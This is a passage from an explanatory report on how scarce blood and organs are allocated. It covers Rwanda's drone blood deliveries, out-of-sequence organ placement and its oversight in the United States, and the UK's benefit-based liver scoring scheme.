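If a drone turns back with a fault before the drop, it brings the blood back to the centre. If it lands by parachute elsewhere, operators drive out to retrieve it. Bainbridge describes how they recover the aircraft, but not who tells the hospital or whether staff automatically resend the order.

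If an order takes 10 minutes to prepare and 30 to fly, the blood should arrive 40 minutes after the request. If the drone comes down 20 minutes into the flight and staff immediately start on a replacement, the second package arrives 70 minutes after the original request. Any delay in noticing the failure or deciding to replace the units adds to that.

Splitting an order between drones limits how much blood is lost if a flight fails. In 2019 each drone could carry three units, so an order for six needed two drones, and the hospital would still receive three units if one flight failed. Splitting does not help when bad weather or an airspace closure stops every flight. The hospital then needs a vehicle, and staff should send for one before they know how long the stoppage will last.

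### Why priority has to come before launch

Stopping a flight is quick because the instruction is simple and the response is planned in advance. An air traffic controller who needs clear airspace doesn't have to know which patient is waiting for the blood. Redirecting the drone to another hospital, however, requires a safe route, enough battery, and staff there to collect the package. Somebody must also decide that a patient there needs the blood more than the patient at the first hospital, which is still expecting it.

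Zipline's routes run from a distribution centre to a delivery point. At Pea Ridge, its software plans a path from the launch site to each delivery site and applies the flight restrictions in its database. A drone halfway to one hospital may have no approved path to another. The drone's battery lasts 130 minutes, 30 minutes longer than the longest flight in Bimpe's account. That may be enough for a short hold, but not for a long detour near the end of the longest route. Neither Bimpe nor Bainbridge describes an operator changing a drone's destination in flight.

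There may also be very little time to decide whether to redirect a delivery. According to the FAA's December 2022 assessment of the same title for Salt Lake City, the drone needs only about six seconds to descend, release its package and climb again. On a four-minute flight to Kabgayi, someone would have to notice the competing request, compare the patients and send an instruction before the drop. After the drop, only the hospital could send the blood elsewhere.

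Recalling a drone on a longer flight can take more time than it saves. Suppose the Muhanga centre sends its last two O D negative units to restock hospital A, 40 minutes away. Thirty minutes into the flight, hospital B, 20 minutes from the centre, requests them for a bleeding patient. Even if an operator can recall the drone, it needs 30 minutes to return, staff need 10 to prepare another launch, and the second flight takes 20. Hospital B gets the blood after an hour, compared with 30 minutes if the units had still been at the centre.

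The centre could avoid this by keeping a minimum stock of each blood group for emergencies and filling restocking orders only from what was left. The health ministry or national blood service could decide in advance who settles a conflict between two emergencies. The reserve would leave hospital A with less blood on its own shelves if a patient there started bleeding. Knowledge at Wharton reports that 40 per cent of deliveries were for emergencies and 60 per cent for restocking, so staff must often handle both kinds of order. As in England, hospitals would also have a reason to call ordinary orders emergencies.

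Flight records alone could not show whether staff had applied such a rule fairly. The FAA waiver requires Zipline to record the date, place and duration of each flight, the aircraft, the people in charge and any malfunction, but not what the drone carried or why that order went first. A reviewer would need the time and stated purpose of each competing request, the stock available at that moment, and the name of the person who chose between them.

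### What the 2022 study measured

The best-known study of the service's speed is Nisingizwe and colleagues (2022), published in The Lancet Global Health. HTN's *The Lancet publishes results of study on drone use to deliver blood* (2022) describes it as a retrospective, cross-sectional study with a time series analysis. The government had started the service with 20 health facilities. The researchers used existing records and did not randomly assign hospitals or orders to drones or road vehicles.

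The systematic review *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use* gives the main results. Drones delivered 12,733 orders between 17 March 2017 and 31 December 2019, taking 49.6 minutes on average, including preparation. The researchers compared the drones' median time without preparation with two estimates for road delivery, in minutes:

| Source of road time | Road median | Drone median | Time saved |
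|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated driving time | 120 | 41 | 79 |
| Google Maps | 139 | 41 | 98 |

The drone times come from actual deliveries, but the road times are estimates for trips that were never made. The lower quartile and median of these estimates are both exactly 120 minutes, which suggests that many people rounded to two hours. If the 120 minutes includes preparing the order, it should be compared with the drones' full time of about 50 minutes, which reduces the saving to about 70 minutes.

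This kind of comparison is good evidence that drones were usually much faster. It cannot show the exact time saved on a particular order, because a road might have been flooded or a driver unavailable that day. *Using unmanned aerial vehicles (drones) to improve access to blood* (Datta, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) reports savings of 3 to 211 minutes, depending on the facility. It also cites a World Health Organization category for emergencies in which patients need blood within 60 minutes. An average delivery leaves only about 10 minutes of that hour for everything else.

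Delivery times do not show whether patients received transfusions sooner. The review *Current and potential uses of drones in healthcare delivery in sub-Saharan Africa* similarly argues that faster delivery matters only if it changes treatment delays, stock or testing in practice. The other main result was a two-thirds fall in the number of wasted blood units, reported in UBC News' *Drones get blood to patients faster* (2022). Drones are a plausible cause, because a hospital that can get blood quickly needs to keep less of it, but other changes in how hospitals ordered or stored blood could have contributed.

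### Deaths, stock and distance

A later study by Jeon, Lucarelli and colleagues, in *Frontiers in Operations*, gives stronger evidence about patients. Because hospitals joined the service at different times, they could compare the change at hospitals that had started using drones with the change over the same period at hospitals that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of national trends, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

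Knowledge at Wharton reports that deaths in hospital fell by 51 per cent among women with postpartum haemorrhage (heavy bleeding after childbirth) and by 30 per cent among trauma patients. *Transforming blood product logistics in Africa through drone delivery*, by Haruna, who works for Zipline, and Acker, describes the first figure as a fall in maternal mortality. That is too broad, because the figure excludes deaths from other causes and deaths outside hospital. *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services* treats the 51 per cent as awaiting independent confirmation, because its authors knew of it only from outside the peer-reviewed literature. *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management* has accepted the study behind the 51 per cent figure, but one of the study's authors works at Rwanda's health ministry, so confirmation by an unconnected team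 would still be valuable.

Survival improved mainly at hospitals close to a distribution centre. These hospitals also gave more transfusions, especially of platelets and plasma, which they could not store themselves. More distant hospitals reduced their stocks and waste without a comparable fall in deaths, possibly because a drone can still arrive too late even when it is much faster than a car.

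According to Knowledge at Wharton, hospitals using drones cut their red cell stocks by 63 per cent and their waste by 40 per cent. Smaller stocks make a hospital more dependent on the next flight. Suppose a hospital used 5 units a day and kept 30. After a 63 per cent cut it would keep 11, so its reserve would fall from six days' use to about two. It might then run short of blood during an airspace closure that it could once have waited out. Staff would also run out more often, so more of their requests would be emergencies.

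### The service in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the US government said it would grant Zipline $150 million to expand in five African countries, one of which is Rwanda. Rwanda signed an expansion agreement in February 2026. WXXI News reported that Zipline was managing nearly all of the country's pharmaceutical supplies and deliveries by August. The company still had two distribution centres, at Muhanga and in Kayonza district in the east. The Rio Times' *Zipline Value Nearly Triples to US$21.5B* (2026) reported in November that a third was to follow in Karongi district. Zipline also plans a separate urban service in places such as Kigali, the capital, which accounts for about 40 per cent of the country's healthcare demand, but it has given no starting date there.

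Kayitana said that drones could already reach any point in Rwanda in under 30 minutes. In 2019, the farthest hospital served from Muhanga was 80 kilometres away, a flight of about 48 minutes at about 100 kilometres an hour. Reaching it in under 30 minutes would require a closer centre or a faster drone.

The new centre should bring more hospitals within the range where the later study found fewer deaths. It will also leave fewer scarce units at each centre. If the blood service had ten O D negative units to divide among three centres, each would get three or four, about one drone's load in 2019. A patient near Karongi who needed six units would still wait for a flight from Muhanga or Kayonza, unless the service had decided beforehand to keep more O D negative blood in the west.

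## Organs placed out of sequence in the United States

In the United States, software ranks the candidates for a donated organ and staff must offer it to each in turn, whereas staff in Rwanda choose between competing hospitals before a drone takes off. In 2024, US staff departed from the ranked order for almost one in five transplants from deceased donors.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) maintains the national waiting list and writes the allocation rules. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. About 55 procurement organisations, each covering its own part of the country, recover organs from people who have died. They offer the organs to transplant programmes, the hospital teams that list patients and operate on them. A contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing, runs the matching software and will continue to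 under a new contract, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

### How an offer reaches a patient

For each organ, the software produces a numbered list of candidates called the match run. About 90,000 candidates wait for a kidney each year. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) describes a kidney ranking that is based mainly on waiting time but also accounts for distance, gives children priority, and allows for antibodies that make a patient hard to match. Each lung candidate receives a points total that includes estimates of survival, as the British score for liver patients does.

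OPTN (2025) told HRSA in a reply dated 31 March that procurement organisations typically send offers as a series of electronic notifications to patients at different programmes. A programme with several patients near the top of the list can therefore account for several places on it. Programmes can also set filters to screen out organs they do not want. If a patient misses an organ because of a filter, that is not an override, since the programme chose not to receive such offers.

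A programme that declines an offer enters a refusal code. If the procurement organisation passes over a patient without making an offer, it enters a bypass code instead. The difference matters because a refusal code means that the patient's own doctors had the chance to say yes. OPTN (2025), in a letter of 3 June, identified five bypass codes as signs of allocation out of sequence and listed the faults of each:

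| Code | Reason for passing over the patient | Problem with the code |
|---|---|---|
| 861 | Transport, distance or weather | Written justifications vary and are hard to analyse |
| 862 | Urgent placement of the donor's organ | Same problem as 861 |
| 863 | An attempt at expedited placement, including limits on operating room or family time | Staff sometimes use it when 861 or 862 would fit better |
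| 887 | Expedited placement through the software's own workflow | Procurement staff cannot enter it themselves |
| 799 | Other, with an explanation in free text | No consistent logic, growing use, and wide variation between organisations |

Staff do not have to enter these codes at the time. A procurement organisation has 30 days to complete the record of a match run, so the network's computer system has no reliable timestamps to show whether staff stopped following the list before or after surgeons removed the organ.

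### How many programmes staff can ask

The time an organ can survive in storage, counted from when the surgeon cuts off its blood supply, limits how far down the list staff can go:

programmes asked = (storage limit − travel and preparation time) ÷ time per answer × programmes asked at once

In a hypothetical case, a kidney stays usable for 24 hours, and travel and preparation take 8 of them. That leaves 16 hours for offers. If each transplant programme takes an hour to answer and staff ask one at a time, they can reach 16 programmes. If the first programme willing to take the kidney is 25th on the list, the kidney goes to waste.

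Staff can gain time by making offers before the operation to remove the organs. A transplant programme may still accept an organ and then withdraw, for instance after a surgeon has seen it, which delays placement. With a heart, a late withdrawal may leave no time to work through the list again.

### Why procurement organisations began to skip the list

Allocation out of sequence used to be rare. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring* puts it at about 1 in 45 transplanted organs in 2018 and lists several suspected causes of the later rise. Procurement organisations were recovering more kidneys of lower expected quality and more organs from donors whose hearts had stopped. Transplant programmes also turned down organs that met their own stated acceptance criteria.

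A change in geographic priority probably contributed to out-of-sequence placement. On 15 March 2021 the network replaced priority within local donation areas with priority inside a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor hospital. The change was meant to make access fairer, and kidney transplants increased after it. But according to *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, the number of offers also rose and some kidneys took longer to place. Asking more programmes, at greater distances, uses up more of a kidney's storage time.

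Federal regulators added pressure by judging procurement organisations on how many of their organs were transplanted. While the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which certifies these organisations, was preparing the rule, several commenters objected that the allocation system sometimes used up all the available time and that regulators should not punish an organisation for that. According to OPTN's March reply, CMS disagreed. It cited a clause in the network's governing regulation that allows a transplant programme to use an organ for another patient rather than waste it, and said that the allocation system's limits did not excuse a failure to place a usable organ.

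A procurement organisation worried about losing a kidney can call a programme known for accepting organs that others refuse. Yu and colleagues explain that this programme may then give the kidney to any of its patients, whatever their priority. The override therefore changes both which hospital receives the kidney and how the patient is chosen. The programmes that were skipped may never learn that the kidney was available.

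Some transplant specialists defend the practice when staff use it properly. *Fixing a Mismatch* argues that most surgeons would rather transplant an older kidney locally and quickly than wait hours while distant centres decline it. Delay can lead to the loss of the kidney or make it slow to start working after the operation.

### Who may use the wastage exception

The clause CMS cited is section 121.7(f) of the OPTN Final Rule, the federal regulation that governs the network. It lets a transplant programme transplant an organ into any medically suitable candidate if the organ would otherwise not be used. On 21 February 2025, HRSA (2025) told the network that the clause does not give procurement organisations this power. The clause applies when a programme has received an organ and finds that the intended patient cannot use it.

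HRSA also requires a programme to show that the individual organ would have gone to waste, and a general wish to avoid waste is not enough. The programme must also report the circumstances to the network and the procurement organisation. HRSA directed the network to ban "batched" offers, which go to a programme instead of a named patient, and to define what counts as an offer. Staff were making some offers by personal phone and text message, which neither the network nor HRSA could audit.

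The directive was partly a response to suspected favouritism. In November 2024, members of the network's compliance committee had discussed a procurement organisation that often placed organs with a local centre out of sequence. The organisation's chief executive had business ties to the centre, and the members were concerned that the organisation might be diverting organs.

The leaders of OPTN's Operations and Safety Committee made the procurement side's case in a preamble to OPTN's March reply. They described out-of-sequence placement as an attempt to reduce the number of unused organs while serving patients' interests, in an allocation system that could not cope with increasingly complex donors. They pointed to CMS's conflicting demands and said HRSA's proposed tasks would not solve the whole problem. The committee wanted to add criteria for permitting the practice in limited circumstances.

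In June the network returned to the legal question, arguing that some out-of-sequence placement was consistent with policy under section 121.7(f). Three days later, HRSA (2025) accepted the network's definition of the practice but rejected that argument. It replied that the five codes record decisions by procurement organisations, and that government lawyers had determined that the section does not authorise those organisations to make out-of-sequence offers.

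HRSA's reading of the clause is the better one, because the clause names only transplant programmes. But under that reading, nobody has the authority to depart from the list for a kidney that no programme has accepted. If 30 programmes have refused a kidney and only a few hours remain, the procurement organisation must keep to the list even if it can see that the kidney may be lost. A programme far down the list might use the kidney at once, but it cannot invoke the exception for an organ it has not received.

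The directive did allow for a pre-authorised override. HRSA let the network resume work on expedited placement protocols, provided that it published each one, with its monitoring measures, before anyone used it. A notice that The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025) dates to 11 August told procurement organisations that no such protocol had been approved. OPTN's *Staying Compliant* told them to follow the match run in the meantime, and said that the compliance committee would take further action if the volume of out-of-sequence placements stayed high.

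### Whether the practice has declined

The published percentages count different things:

| Period | Share out of sequence | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 1% | All organs, basis not given | Wilkerson |
| 2024 | About 18% | All organs, basis not given | Wilkerson |
| 2024 | 19% | Transplants from deceased donors | Becker's Hospital Review |
| 2024 | 22.6% | Deceased-donor kidney transplants | Yu and colleagues |
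| June 2025 | 15.2% | Organ allocations | Becker's Hospital Review |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | 15.5% | Organ allocations at the median procurement organisation | HRSA |

The first two figures come from *AOOS Workgroup Update* (Wilkerson, 2025), a letter from the chair of the network's working group on allocation out of sequence. *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites The New York Times for the 19 per cent and a public dashboard for the 15.2 per cent. The government launched that dashboard in August 2025 so that patients and clinicians could follow the trend, according to HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool*.

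The first figure covers a year of transplants and the second a month of allocations. An allocation may not end in a transplant, and one allocation can include two organs for the same patient. The figures therefore do not show that the practice fell by 3.8 percentage points between 2024 and June 2025.

HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*, which uses the dashboard's data, gives a later figure of 15.5 per cent, but this is the median rate among 55 procurement organisations, not the share of all allocations. The median counts each organisation equally, however many organs it handled. If one organisation made 1,000 allocations, 30 per cent of them out of sequence, and two others made 100 each, at 10 and 5 per cent, the median would be 10 per cent but the share of all allocations would be 26 per cent. The 15.5 per cent also covers a whole year, so it could mask a steep fall in the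 final months.

HRSA's comparisons within its own data are better evidence of a decline. Minutes of the network's board meeting on 20 November 2025 (OPTN, 2025) describe a significant national fall across all organs. It was steepest for lungs, where the out-of-sequence rate was approaching its level before the scoring system changed in 2023. The board's April 2026 minutes (OPTN, 2026) again report less out-of-sequence activity since 2025. Neither set of minutes gives a percentage. Some of the fall may be due to closer scrutiny, and in November board members were already discussing whether the decline would last.

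The definition is imperfect. Staff who run a second match for the same organ may enter code 799 for patients who refused it in the first match, although nobody skipped them. In August 2025, HRSA (2025) was still asking the network which match run to count when an organ had several, and how to count transplants of more than one organ. A different answer to either question could change the rate even if practice stayed the same.

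Short storage times cannot fully explain why organs are placed out of sequence. The sample compliance report shows that, over the year to November 2025, the median procurement organisation placed 18.5 per cent of its kidneys, 16.1 per cent of its livers, 10.7 per cent of its lungs and 4.9 per cent of its hearts out of sequence. If time pressure alone drove the practice, this order would probably be reversed, because hearts have the shortest storage time of these organs and kidneys the longest. A plausible reason is that programmes settle most heart offers before the donor operation and are much harder to persuade to accept a doubtful kidney.

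### Whether skipping saved kidneys

Yu and colleagues studied pairs of kidneys from the same donor. Both kidneys share the donor's age, illnesses and cause of death, so if a programme accepted one in sequence, poor donor quality should not explain why the other was placed out of sequence. The researchers started with registry data on about 92,000 kidneys transplanted between 2020 and 2024 and kept the 15,602 whose donors had at least one kidney placed out of sequence. Of these donors, 4,313 had one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence.

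For the second kidney in these split pairs, the median position at which staff left the list fell from 393 in 2020 to 28 in 2024. The number of hospitals that had received an offer by that point fell less, from 14 to 10. The number of such kidneys rose from 97 in 2020, when they came from 15 procurement organisations, to 1,698 in 2024, when they came from all 56.

Researchers often consider a kidney hard to place only after it has passed about 100 positions on the list. In 2024, staff had left the list by position 77 for three quarters of the second kidneys, so most of these kidneys did not meet that definition at that point.

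| | Kidney placed in sequence | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median position of the recipient | 9 | 462 |
| Median time in cold storage | 19.4 hours | 24.1 hours |
| Median distance travelled | 122 nautical miles | 164 nautical miles |
| Recipients who had not yet started dialysis | 10% | 17% |
| Median time on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23% | 29% |

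The out-of-sequence kidneys spent longer in storage and travelled farther, although placing them out of sequence is meant to save time. In 2024, only 15 per cent of the second kidneys went to the hospital that had already accepted the first from the same donor. Recipients of the out-of-sequence kidneys were also more likely to be white and to have a university degree, but Yu and colleagues do not establish why. One possible reason is that a programme choosing freely among its patients will prefer those who are healthy and ready to come in at short notice, and such patients tend to be better off.

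Recipients of the second kidneys did no worse than the other group. After adjustment for recipients' characteristics, their risk of death was 16 per cent lower, with an uncertainty range from 30 per cent lower to 2 per cent higher. The comparison leaves out the patients harmed by the override, those above position 462 who stayed on dialysis.

These results cast doubt on many of the decisions, but they cannot show how many kidneys staff saved by skipping candidates on the list. The cohort includes only transplanted kidneys, so it leaves out any that went unused because staff followed the list. Also, a hospital that accepts one doubtful kidney may refuse the donor's other kidney because taking both would double its risk.

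Surgeons also sometimes prefer one kidney to the other, but the registry does not record injuries or unusual anatomy in a single kidney. Of the second kidneys, 58 per cent were right kidneys, which surgeons often like less because the vein is shorter. The figure would have been about 50 per cent if the side had made no difference. This suggests that anatomy influenced some decisions, but far too few to explain a 17-fold increase over four years.

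Yu suggested in an interview in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (2026) that established links between particular procurement organisations and hospitals may also affect who receives these kidneys. Joel Adler, a co-author of the study, blamed conflicting outside pressures on organisations, which he said make workarounds almost inevitable. He added that hardly anyone disputes the need for some kind of rescue route.

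### Livers, and the government's claim about waste

Practice varies even more for livers. ConsultantLive reports on a national study that Lin, Lee and Saghafian presented at a conference in November 2025. In it, the share of livers placed out of sequence ranged from 3.5 to 40.2 per cent across procurement organisations. Fifteen of the 57 organisations made half of all such placements, and certain hospitals repeatedly received livers over long distances.

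Some concentration is expected because large organisations handle more livers. Differences between donors could explain part of the range, but a more than elevenfold difference suggests that organisations disagree about when a liver is at risk. The researchers left open whether the practice increased the use of livers. An organisation at 40 per cent might be saving livers that others lose, or it might be abandoning the list too early.

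The government argues that skipping does not reduce waste. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* notes that more organs went unused while the practice spread. The August compliance notice adds that procurement organisations with higher rates of skipping tend to have more unused organs.

Both observations could also arise because organisations that recover many marginal organs probably lose more of them and skip more often to try to place them. Research cited in OPTN's March reply found that the organisations that skipped most often for kidneys performed more biopsies and handled more low-quality kidneys. Without skipping, the waste might have been greater. The government's figures therefore weaken the claim that skipping solves the problem of waste, but they do not rule out that it saves some organs.

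HRSA's monthly compliance reports cannot settle the question either, because their data leave out organs that no programme accepted. A fair test would need to include those organs. It could take kidneys of similar quality that had reached the same position on the list after the same time in storage, and compare how many were transplanted when organisations stopped following the list and when they kept to it.

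### Acceptances rewritten as refusals

Any such test also depends on an accurate record of who received an offer and how they responded. On 2 December 2025, HRSA (2025) warned the network that its match-run data might not provide one. Mid-America Transplant, a procurement organisation, had described a practice it called an "open offer", in which a programme accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup candidate of its own choice. The procurement organisation then usually changes the first patient's "yes" to a "no" in the computer system.

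Suppose a programme accepts a kidney for its patient at position 3 and then gives it to another of its patients, at position 40. Staff change the acceptance at position 3 to a refusal. If they also enter refusals for positions 4 to 39, the final record shows 39 refusals followed by an acceptance. No bypass code remains, so the transplant counts as in sequence.

HRSA identified three false impressions that such a change creates: that the first patient never accepted the organ, that the backup candidate received an ordinary offer, and that the programme did not move the organ after accepting it. Moving the organ may have been lawful. If the first patient had a fever that morning and the kidney would otherwise have gone to waste, the programme could have used the wastage exception openly. Changing the record hides both legitimate use and abuse of the exception.

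The change can also mislead people about the first patient. The February directive asked the network to record the number of organs that programmes had refused on each patient's behalf. If the record were rewritten, a patient who had been about to receive a kidney would find it listed as refused by their own doctors.

HRSA found other unexplained changes in the raw data. Some "yes" or "no" answers later became bypasses, and some refusals became acceptances. The final match-run data keep only the latest answer for each candidate, so researchers who use them do not see the earlier answers, at least some of which survive in the raw data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted out-of-sequence kidneys because programmes enter refusals for patients whom an open offer has passed over.

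This also makes the reported decline harder to interpret. If organisations under scrutiny enter fewer bypass codes and more refusals, the official rate falls without any more patients receiving their offers. HRSA anticipated a similar problem in June 2025, when it told the network to watch for new kinds of non-compliance that the five codes would miss. Nothing in the minutes indicates that this explains the fall, but an audit of the raw data could check whether it does.

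### A time-stamped offer and a fast route for kidneys

In January 2026 the working group presented a draft definition of an offer to the network's board. According to the meeting's minutes (OPTN, 2026), a valid offer would have to go through the network's electronic system, name a specific donor and candidate, carry a timestamp, and be open to full audit. A telephone call to a surgeon would no longer count. A reviewer could see when each patient's team received the offer and compare that time with how much longer the organ would remain usable.

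The group also proposed a standard expedited route for kidneys that are hard to place. A kidney would have to meet set thresholds to qualify, and programmes would have a limited time to decide. In March 2025 board leaders had suggested basing criteria on position in the match run or time in cold storage. The expedited route would authorise in advance an override that now depends on the private judgement of procurement staff.

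A threshold based only on position in the sequence could be reached too late for a kidney whose first programme withdrew after 15 hours. One based only on storage time could reward an organisation for working slowly, because any kidney would qualify if staff waited long enough. Requiring both a minimum storage time and a minimum number of real offers would reduce that incentive.

The board also discussed concurrent acceptance, which could save time without skipping anyone. Once a kidney qualified for the expedited route, several programmes would assess it at the same time, and it would go to the highest-ranked candidate whose programme accepted it. In the earlier invented example, asking five programmes an hour instead of one would let staff reach 80 programmes in 16 hours, including the 25th, which wanted the kidney. However, programmes would have to assess many kidneys that then went to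 someone else.

*Fixing a Mismatch* proposes changing the ranking so that older kidneys go first to older patients nearby. Placements that surgeons now make out of sequence would then follow the list. This would remove the need for an override in the most common difficult cases, but the network would have to decide openly that older patients should have priority for those kidneys and younger patients for the others.

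Progress has been slow. By February 2026, the working group had sent its drafts to HRSA and was reviewing the agency's comments (OPTN, 2026). In April the board heard that some components were still in development and others were on hold, partly because they depended on replacing the network's computer systems. The network originally estimated that new rules on offers would take 19 to 36 months after HRSA approved the plan.

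Two proposed federal rules may also affect out-of-sequence allocation. Hall Render's *Proposed OPO Rule Signals Broad Operational and Compliance Changes* (2026) reports that CMS raised concerns about the practice in its January proposal for procurement organisations. In August, Mintz expected the final version late in 2026. HRSA has separately proposed a rule to strengthen its oversight of the network, according to the American Society of Transplantation (AST, 2026). Procurement organisations need the two agencies to agree on what to do with a kidney that will soon be unusable.

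### Changing the lung score to reduce skipping

OPTN changed how it ranks lung candidates before it had finished its rules on offers. In October 2025, HRSA's preliminary analysis linked a rise in out-of-sequence lung placement to the scoring system introduced in 2023. Under that system, 10 per cent of the points depended on how close the candidate's hospital was to the donor. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* explains that the board raised this "placement efficiency" share to 15 per cent and cut every other part of the score in proportion. The board also adopted a new scale for converting distance into points.

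Two invented candidates illustrate the effect. Candidate A has 45 points for medical and other factors and 2 of the 10 points for distance, for a total of 47. Candidate B has 38 and 8, for a total of 46, so A ranks first. The new weights multiply the distance points by 1.5 and the other points by 85/90. Leaving aside the new distance scale, A now has 42.5 + 3 = 45.5 points and B has 35.9 + 12 = 47.9. The lungs go to B, who is nearer, but no one has skipped A, because B now ranks first on the list.

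The network's lung committee had only weeks to model the change, and found that raising the share above 15 per cent was associated with more deaths on the waiting list. At 15 per cent, with the new distance scale, lungs would travel much shorter distances and most of the harm to children and to patients with blood group O would disappear, but short patients would remain vulnerable. All members were uncomfortable about acting while skipping was already falling, but they voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, to recommend this version if the board insisted on immediate action. The board then approved the increase to 15 per cent as an emergency measure, by 30 votes to 2.

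Patient groups objected to both the change and the procedure. In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other organisations, argued that skipping had largely resolved itself for lungs, that there was too little evidence to say whether it had mattered clinically, and that the new weights would increase deaths among the patients hardest to match. The foundation also complained that the board had overridden the committee's unanimous view. This fairly describes the committee's unease but leaves out the vote on a fallback.

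The new score took effect on 7 May 2026, before the public could formally comment. Directors of lung programmes in California and Washington asked the network to suspend it, arguing that the 2023 system had aimed to reduce geographic inequality and that the amendment would restore that inequality. A study of 3,917 lung transplant candidates, reported by RT Magazine, supports part of their concern. It found that patients in the western United States already had fewer effectively available donors than those in parts of the Midwest and South. Extra points for being close to a donor are worth less to patients with few donors nearby.

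One commenter, Neeraj Sinha, first opposed the amendment and then partly changed his mind. He thought that giving more weight to distance might weaken the incentive to keep patients waiting until they were extremely ill, when they score more points for urgency. He argued that this could save years of life overall, although deaths on the waiting list might rise at first. The network itself expects only shorter journeys, simpler logistics and better compliance, and accepts that some out-of-sequence placement will continue.

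The emergency amendment expires 12 months after it took effect unless the board adopts or replaces it. By then the board should be able to compare deaths on the waiting list by region, height and blood group. The effect on out-of-sequence placement will be harder to judge. The rate for lungs had been falling for months before the new weights applied, so a lower rate afterwards would not show that the weights had worked.

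## Liver allocation by predicted benefit in the United Kingdom

Until 2018, surgeons at each transplant centre in the United Kingdom normally chose which of their own patients received a liver donated in the centre's zone, and most adults who needed a liver were not ranked nationally. On 20 March 2018 NHSBT, which manages organ allocation for the whole country, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme. Software now compares patients at all seven centres and identifies who should be offered the liver. The scheme took this choice away from surgeons, whereas in the American cases procurement staff skipped names on an established list.

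The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three ways to rank patients for a liver transplant. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first, though some will not live long after the operation. Ranking by utility favours those who should live longest with the new liver, so more of the sickest die waiting. Ranking by benefit combines the two by favouring those whose lives the transplant should extend the most. A working group compared several schemes, looking for the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration, and in November 2014 it recommended ranking by benefit.

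### How the score works

For each available liver, the software calculates a transplant benefit score for every eligible patient:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient that go into the score, including age, blood test results and, for patients with cancer, the number and size of their tumours. Another six concern the donor, so a patient's score changes from one liver to the next. Statisticians estimate the weight of each input from the records of earlier patients, and the weights stay fixed until people revise them.

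Two invented patients show how the subtraction works. Five years is about 1,826 days, so neither figure can exceed that.

| | Patient A, aged 63 | Patient B, aged 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days alive with the transplant | 1,580 | 1,620 |
| Expected days alive without it | 300 | 900 |
| Score | 1,280 | 720 |

The liver goes to A because A's expected survival without a transplant is 600 days shorter than the other patient's. Their expected survival with a transplant differs by only 40 days, because both figures are close to the five-year maximum. Doctors only list patients with a good chance of surviving five years with a new liver, so a score of this kind probably depends much more on need than on utility.

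Only patients within 20 kilograms of the donor's weight enter this ranking, and blood group rules also apply. A separate list covers variant syndromes, conditions such as unbearable itching that can justify a transplant even when the patient's risk of dying is fairly low. For each liver, the software makes a random draw with a 10 per cent chance of offering it to this list. Waiting time sets the order of patients on this list but does not count for anyone else.

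### How much choice surgeons lost

A centre may accept a named offer only for the patient named. But the score covers only livers from donors whose death was confirmed by brain-stem tests. If death was confirmed after the donor's heart stopped, the liver still goes first to the centre serving the zone where the donor died, and the surgeons there can give it to any suitable patient on their list.

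NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, with data to September 2025, allows an estimate of how often each method was used. Of 6,623 transplants from deceased donors, about 2,390 (36 per cent) followed offers to patients ranked by score. Centres chose the recipients of slightly more livers, 2,476, of which 1,699 came from donors whose hearts had stopped and 777 were others that another centre had turned down. The comparison is approximate because some counts leave out the early months of the pandemic and one liver can serve two patients. Most of the remaining transplants went to children, emergency patients and other priority groups.

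NHSBT also temporarily returned the choice of recipient to surgeons. On 27 March 2020, its medical team and the chair of its Liver Advisory Group, the specialist committee that writes the allocation policy, agreed that centres could consider an offer for any of their patients. This override suspended the ranking nationwide and needed only those two parties' agreement. Offers to named patients resumed on 9 July.

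### Age and the five-year limit

The strongest published criticism is that the score disadvantages younger patients. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, modelled the score and found that predicted benefit rises with age. In their model, some older patients who were not ill enough to meet the usual minimum for joining the waiting list would outscore many younger patients with very severe disease. The study shows how the formula treats age but does not count younger patients who died as a result.

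The five-year limit contributes to the problem. Suppose that A would live 12 years with a transplant and one without, while B would live 35 years with it and three without. The transplant would add 11 years to A's life and 32 to B's. The score counts only the first five years, so it omits most of B's gain.

B can probably wait longer than A, which is a good reason to treat A first. But when the next liver becomes available, another patient like A may have joined the list. B's score may rise only as B's health gets worse, and by then B may have lost years of work and family life. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, quotes a patient who waited over three years and was too ill to work by the second year. The organisations want the score to include quality of life and survival beyond five years. They attribute the five-year limit to a lack of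 longer-term data when the scheme began.

There is also a case for the present ranking. Attia and colleagues note that the scheme moved livers from younger to older patients and evened out death rates across the age range. Older patients had previously been more likely to die waiting. A longer horizon would move many of them back down the ranking, and it would depend on predictions decades ahead, when doctors find even five-year predictions hard to make. The score also did not create the whole gap in waiting times. Younger patients already waited longer before 2018, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*, though that is a secondary account.

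The choice is between giving everyone a similar chance of surviving the wait and gaining the most years of life from each liver. Better statistics could improve the predictions under either aim, but they cannot show which aim to choose.

### Patients with liver cancer

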